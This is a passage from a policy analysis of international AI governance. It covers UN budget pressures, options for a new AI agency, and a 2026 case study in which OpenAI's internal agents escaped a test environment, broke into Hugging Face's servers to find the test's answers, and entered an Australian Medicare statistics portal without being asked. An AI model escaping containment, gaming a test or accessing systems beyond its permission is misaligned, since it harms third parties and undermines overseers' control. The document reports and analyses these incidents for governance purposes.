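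Cybersecurity, the working group's favourite precedent, shows how coordination without a new agency can leave a gap. The ITU helps countries set up emergency response teams, the UN crime office deals with cybercrime, the human rights office deals with violations, and disarmament officials handle attacks by states. These are sensible tasks, but none of them includes investigating a particular attack and establishing who was responsible. Years of coordination have not closed this gap, mainly because powerful states do not want anybody to fill it.

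The same precedent also involved duplication. In December 2018 the General Assembly set up two groups on how states should behave in cyberspace, one proposed by the United States and one by Russia. They met in parallel, and diplomats from small countries had to follow both. Both groups reached agreement in 2021 and their reports were compatible, so the rivalry did less harm than many had feared. But each group produced only voluntary norms, which left little for them to contradict each other about. The outcome might have been worse if they had been writing safety thresholds that developers had to obey.

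It would therefore make sense to leave AI in medicine, aviation and similar fields to the bodies that already oversee those fields, and to consider a central body only for frontier general-purpose models. That scope is close to the "coherent set of issues" that Cihon, Maas and Kemp had in mind. The central body would be smaller than the phrase "international AI agency" suggests, and would have no role in most of what the 45 entities reported to the working group.

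### What the UN can afford

Any proposal for a new body now comes at a time when the UN is shrinking. In September 2025 Guterres proposed cutting the regular budget for 2026 by about 15 per cent and the posts it funds by almost 19 per cent. The General Assembly cut less and approved $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent below the 2025 budget. The UN cannot count on receiving all of that, because at the end of 2025 members owed it a record $1.57 billion in unpaid contributions.

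Far less money is available for AI. Guterres asked for $3,290,400 to carry out the Global Digital Compact in 2025, according to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). This was less than a tenth of one per cent of the regular budget and had to cover digital cooperation in general. The panel and the dialogue must be funded "within existing resources" and by donations from governments, companies and foundations. Donors have to make their contributions public, which is useful because some of them may be the companies whose models the panel assesses.

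In the same package, Guterres had also asked for 22 new posts for mediation and conflict prevention. The committee recommended against at least twelve of them, usually because others in the UN already did similar work. It could object to almost any new post in a larger AI office on the same grounds, because dozens of UN entities report work on AI.

The Secretary-General's review of mandates adds to the pressure. When Guterres presented it in August 2025, he said that the UN system had supported 27,000 meetings of 240 bodies in the previous year, and that the Secretariat had produced 1,100 reports. One report in five attracted fewer than 1,000 downloads. The AI panel's main product is a report and the dialogue is a meeting, so both could easily go unnoticed. To their credit, the states that founded them provided for a review, and the General Assembly may decide during its 2027–28 session whether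 they continue. However, the resolution does not end them automatically if the Assembly makes no decision.

The review can identify duplication, but only the body that issued a mandate can abolish it. Any savings would not automatically fund an AI agency. If UNESCO dropped its readiness assessment, for example, it would keep the money.

A new agency with its own treaty would have its own budget, as the IAEA and the ITU do, so cuts to the UN's regular budget would not affect it directly. But the same governments would fund both. The United States and China are together responsible for about 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and a similar funding formula would make the agency depend financially on the two countries it most needed to inspect.

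The cost would depend heavily on the design. If each auditor or inspector costs $250,000 a year, including travel and support, the 42 auditors in the earlier calculation for certifying states would cost about $10 million, roughly three times the 2025 request for the Global Digital Compact. The 5,000 inspectors in the calculation for on-site verification would cost $1.25 billion, more than a third of the UN's regular budget. The UN could afford the auditors even now, but it could not afford the inspectors unless the United States and China paid for their own, as Scher and colleagues' treaty assumes.

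The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence estimated that a global fund for AI capacity would need between $350 million and $1 billion a year, which it calculated was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. An AI agency could therefore raise its income by charging AI developers for each large training run or each model it tests. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN specialised agency, already gets most of its revenue from the fees that companies and inventors pay to file international patent applications.

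Fees would protect the agency from unpaid contributions, but they would also give it a reason to please its customers, as private auditors have. Governments could reduce this risk by collecting the money themselves, for instance through a levy on large data centres, and giving the agency a fixed amount each year regardless of its findings. The countries that host the data centres would have to pass laws for this, and the scheme would raise little unless the United States did so.

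## One incident and the bodies that could claim it

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, and of an Australian government agency. Neither break-in did much lasting harm, but as in a worse incident, somebody had to tell the victims, find the cause, warn others, improve the standards and decide whether to punish anyone. No court or international body has ruled on either case, so any account of who could do these things is an inference from treaties, statutes and the known facts.

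### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned down some of their usual safeguards for the test. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment. According to OpenAI (2026), they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. The company named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, which it has since deactivated.

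The hacking took place between 9 and 13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The newspaper counted two agents, while the Center on International Cooperation described a swarm. Both may be right, because a developer can run many copies of one model. Still, the difference shows why Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident.

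Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. On 16 July it disclosed the intrusion and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days later. It says its own security team had spotted the unusual activity, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company apparently learned only from Hugging Face's disclosure that its agents had hit an outside firm. Both accounts can be true, since a developer can notice strange behaviour on its own network without knowing that it has reached another company's systems.

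The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its press release of 21 September, the panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

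### The breach in Australia

The Australian breach happened first, on 18 June US time, but the public learned of it last. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, working without the safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After another health agency's site blocked it, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data.

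The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the site's protection to a fence that was not particularly high, but he was worried because the agent had got past it without being asked to.

The tabled documents give these dates, in Australian time:

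- 19 June: the agent breaks in.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after going back over billions of agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first see the email the next afternoon.
- 19 September: nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

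Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September, the day the Security Council discussed frontier AI. OpenAI later apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

### Notifying the affected government

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 more before it sent its email. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. The company's statement that it notified officials after discovering the activity, reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026), is accurate but omits the month between discovery and notification.

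A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, which depended on how closely OpenAI watched its own agents, or the last nine days, a delay that Australia itself has to fix.

No treaty appears to have required OpenAI or the United States to tell Australia anything. Nuclear accidents are covered by a convention that states adopted in 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It requires a country to immediately notify, directly or through the IAEA, any other country that a radiation release might affect. Under the WHO's International Health Regulations, governments must report events that may become an international health emergency within 24 hours. Those regulations did not apply here because the breach of a statistics portal makes nobody ill. If an AI agent disabled hospitals, the WHO could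 help a government that asked for or accepted its aid, but it is unclear whether governments would have to report the incident if there were no risk of disease spreading.

Domestic law has gaps too. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. As passed, the law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category for models that deceive their developer to escape its controls might fit the Hugging Face case better. Either way, the report goes to California's emergency office, which has no duty to forward it to Canberra.

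Australia now plans its own rule. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, an inquiry by the prime minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines. It also criticised the government's incident procedures, which were designed for malicious hackers and not for an agent that no one had told to attack.

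### Investigating the cause and warning others

Police have the clearest legal basis to investigate. The United States and Australia belong to the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires members to criminalise intentional unauthorised access and to help one another collect evidence. INTERPOL can pass requests between the police forces of its 196 member countries, but it has no detectives of its own to search a developer's offices. Australian police can contact the FBI directly, so INTERPOL would matter more to a country with weaker ties to the United States.

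A criminal investigation aims to find an offender rather than to explain why a model behaved as it did. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the Hugging Face attack, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood were to publish their findings and the terms of their engagement, which is a real safeguard, but OpenAI still chose its examiners. The national AI safety institutes have the skills to do this work, but they generally need the developer's consent. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and has done so, though it is disputed whether the AI Act covers models still in testing.

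The Security Council could also investigate under Article 34 of the UN Charter, which covers any situation that might lead to international friction. The panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Stolen health statistics are weak grounds for a Council inquiry. An agent that shut down a neighbouring country's power grid would be much stronger grounds, but an American or Chinese veto could still block the inquiry.

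Aviation has a better arrangement. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built it may take part. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. No AI treaty provides for such investigations, but under a similar rule Australian investigators would have led the inquiry into the Medicare breach, with American officials taking part and OpenAI supplying its records.

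Different bodies can issue warnings about different problems. If an agent exploits a flaw in ordinary software, the developer can tell the vendor, as OpenAI did in July, and national cybersecurity agencies can alert everyone else. INTERPOL can circulate a notice describing a new criminal method. The ITU does not run a warning service for AI incidents.

It is much less clear who should warn other governments that a certain kind of agent tends to escape from tests. The UN panel gave a similar warning in its brief, but it did so 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and it had no right to see unpublished evidence. The brief came out two days before Albanese revealed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least 40 days. The AI Incident Database now lists that breach on its *Services Australia* page, but the database is unofficial, and developers have no duty to report to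 it.

Earlier notice might also have helped OpenAI. If the company had noticed the June breach within days, it would have had about three weeks to tighten its controls before the agents attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether it would have done so, or whether the same controls would have stopped both the breach and the attack.

### Correcting the standards

More bodies could claim the task of setting a standard for keeping an AI agent inside a test environment than any other task. Such a standard would largely concern what a computer may send and receive over a network, so it would fit the ITU's mandate fairly well. ISO and IEC could also write one, and national AI safety institutes know more than any of these three about how such tests work. The result would probably be two or three overlapping standards.

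Better containment would address only the first of the panel's concerns. If training gives agents goals that their developers did not intend, a stronger test environment limits the damage but leaves the goals in place. Nobody yet knows how to write a technical requirement that reliably prevents such goals, so a standards committee could require little more than testing and monitoring.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treats a failure of OpenAI's oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability. OpenAI's own account partly supports this view, since the company had turned down safeguards and its containment did not hold. But the panel does mention neglected cybersecurity, and it has no mandate to decide whether a company is liable. The choice of explanation affects which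 bodies would respond, because standard-setters and researchers deal with technical failures, while regulators and courts deal with failures of oversight.

### Assigning responsibility and deciding on sanctions

Courts would probably struggle with criminal charges, because offences of unauthorised access usually require intent and OpenAI's staff had not told the agent to break into Medicare. Hugging Face's chief executive likewise said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. Albanese said in September that an inquiry would consider criminal charges. In November, reporters asked him whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

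The review proposed a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. The dispute would instead be about which steps were reasonable, and an agreed containment standard would be very useful to a judge deciding that.

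Holding the United States responsible would be harder still. A state is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless the state directed or controlled that conduct. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. There is no public evidence that the US government knew of the breach in June. But it has known since July that such tests can go wrong, so its defence would be weaker if the same thing happened again.

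For now, only national authorities and the European Commission could realistically penalise a developer. According to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026), Australia plans to create a regulator backed by heavy fines. AI companies would have six duties, including security controls at every stage of development, notification of cybersecurity incidents and independent assessment of models. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. Covering every stage would avoid the EU's dispute over unreleased models, but Australia would still be regulating laboratories in California and would rely on its market for leverage. The review wants to increase that leverage by encouraging developers to do research and training in Australia.

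The Security Council could impose sanctions under Article 41 of the Charter, but only after finding a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and the Medicare breach is far from being any of these.

The IAEA has no legal basis for any of these tasks, because neither incident involved atomic energy. Even if an agent broke into the computers of a nuclear power station, the IAEA would have no right to examine the model. It could only advise the government on the plant's security and, if radiation might cross a border, pass on the warnings that the 1986 convention requires.

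### The American-Chinese incident channel

Two days after Albanese's disclosure, the United States and China announced commitments to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They made these commitments at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, on 25 September. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the idea of mutual warnings in talks the weekend before the visit, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026).

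*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI", but the two terms almost certainly mean the same thing here. The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while the State Council said "in" November. Neither announcement defines an incident, sets a deadline for a warning, or names the officials who would send and receive it.

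*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. The channel is therefore a political promise that either side could ignore without breaching a treaty. Work on military crisis communications is proceeding separately, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent still described the incident channel as something the two governments planned to establish. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control.

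The channel could be especially valuable if a government mistook a company's accident for an attack by another state. Hugging Face spent at least five days not knowing who had attacked it. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have traced the attack to American servers and concluded that the US government was responsible. A quick message explaining that a company's test had gone wrong could prevent retaliation, but only if somebody in Beijing answered and officials there believed it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

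All other countries, the UN and the companies are left out. The announcements do not oblige either government to pass a warning on to a third country, even one whose systems an agent has entered. They also do not require developers to inform their own government, and Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident that OpenAI has not reported to it.

Australia's experience suggests that this second omission is more serious, because a hotline between governments does little good if the developer tells neither of them. Australia is a close American ally and already shares intelligence with the United States, so it had far better channels than China will get. It still learned of the breach from a company's email to a public inbox.

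### Tasks, claimants and gaps

The table is based on the law as it stood in early December 2026. Its last column is an inference, which assumes that states gave a new agency only the three powers named in the Norwegian-Finnish call of September: to set standards, to enable verification and to convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

| Task | Who could claim it now | What nobody can do | What the three powers would change |
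|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying the affected government | The developer and its home government, both by choice. The United States and China to each other, once their channel works | Oblige every developer to warn a foreign government | The agency could set a common deadline, which would bind developers only through a treaty or national law |
| Investigating the cause | Police, the EU's AI Office, AI safety institutes with consent, the Security Council in a grave case | Enter a developer's premises on behalf of a foreign victim | Inspectors could examine records, if the treaty gave them access and the developer's country had joined |
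| Warning others | National cybersecurity agencies, INTERPOL, the UN panel | Make a developer share unpublished findings with all countries | States would have a place to meet, but only once a threshold had been crossed |
| Correcting standards | The ITU, ISO and IEC, AI safety institutes, national regulators | Make a containment standard binding worldwide | The agency could choose one text and check whether developers follow it |
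| Assigning responsibility | Police, prosecutors and courts in the countries concerned | Give a ruling that binds a company everywhere | Very little, though courts could use the agency's standards and evidence |
| Deciding on sanctions | National regulators and courts, the European Commission, the Security Council if peace is at risk | Impose worldwide penalties on an American or Chinese developer against its government's veto | Nothing |

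Several bodies already investigate incidents and set standards, so a new agency would need agreements with them. Hardly any existing body handles notification, so the agency could start there without taking over another body's work, but the call leaves incident reports to governments and regional organisations.

The power to convene states would not have covered the Australian case either. The signatories tied that power to a model's abilities, and an agent that gets past a weak barrier has not necessarily crossed any threshold. The July attack would have been a better candidate, since OpenAI called it unprecedented and said it involved state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. Drafters could cover cases like the Australian one by letting any member call a meeting after an incident on its territory, whatever the model's abilities.

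Membership would have mattered most. Australia signed the September call, but the United States did not. If the signatories had founded their agency by then, it could have sent experts to Canberra to examine the damaged portal. But it would have had no right to see OpenAI's records in California, which held most of the evidence about why the agent broke in.
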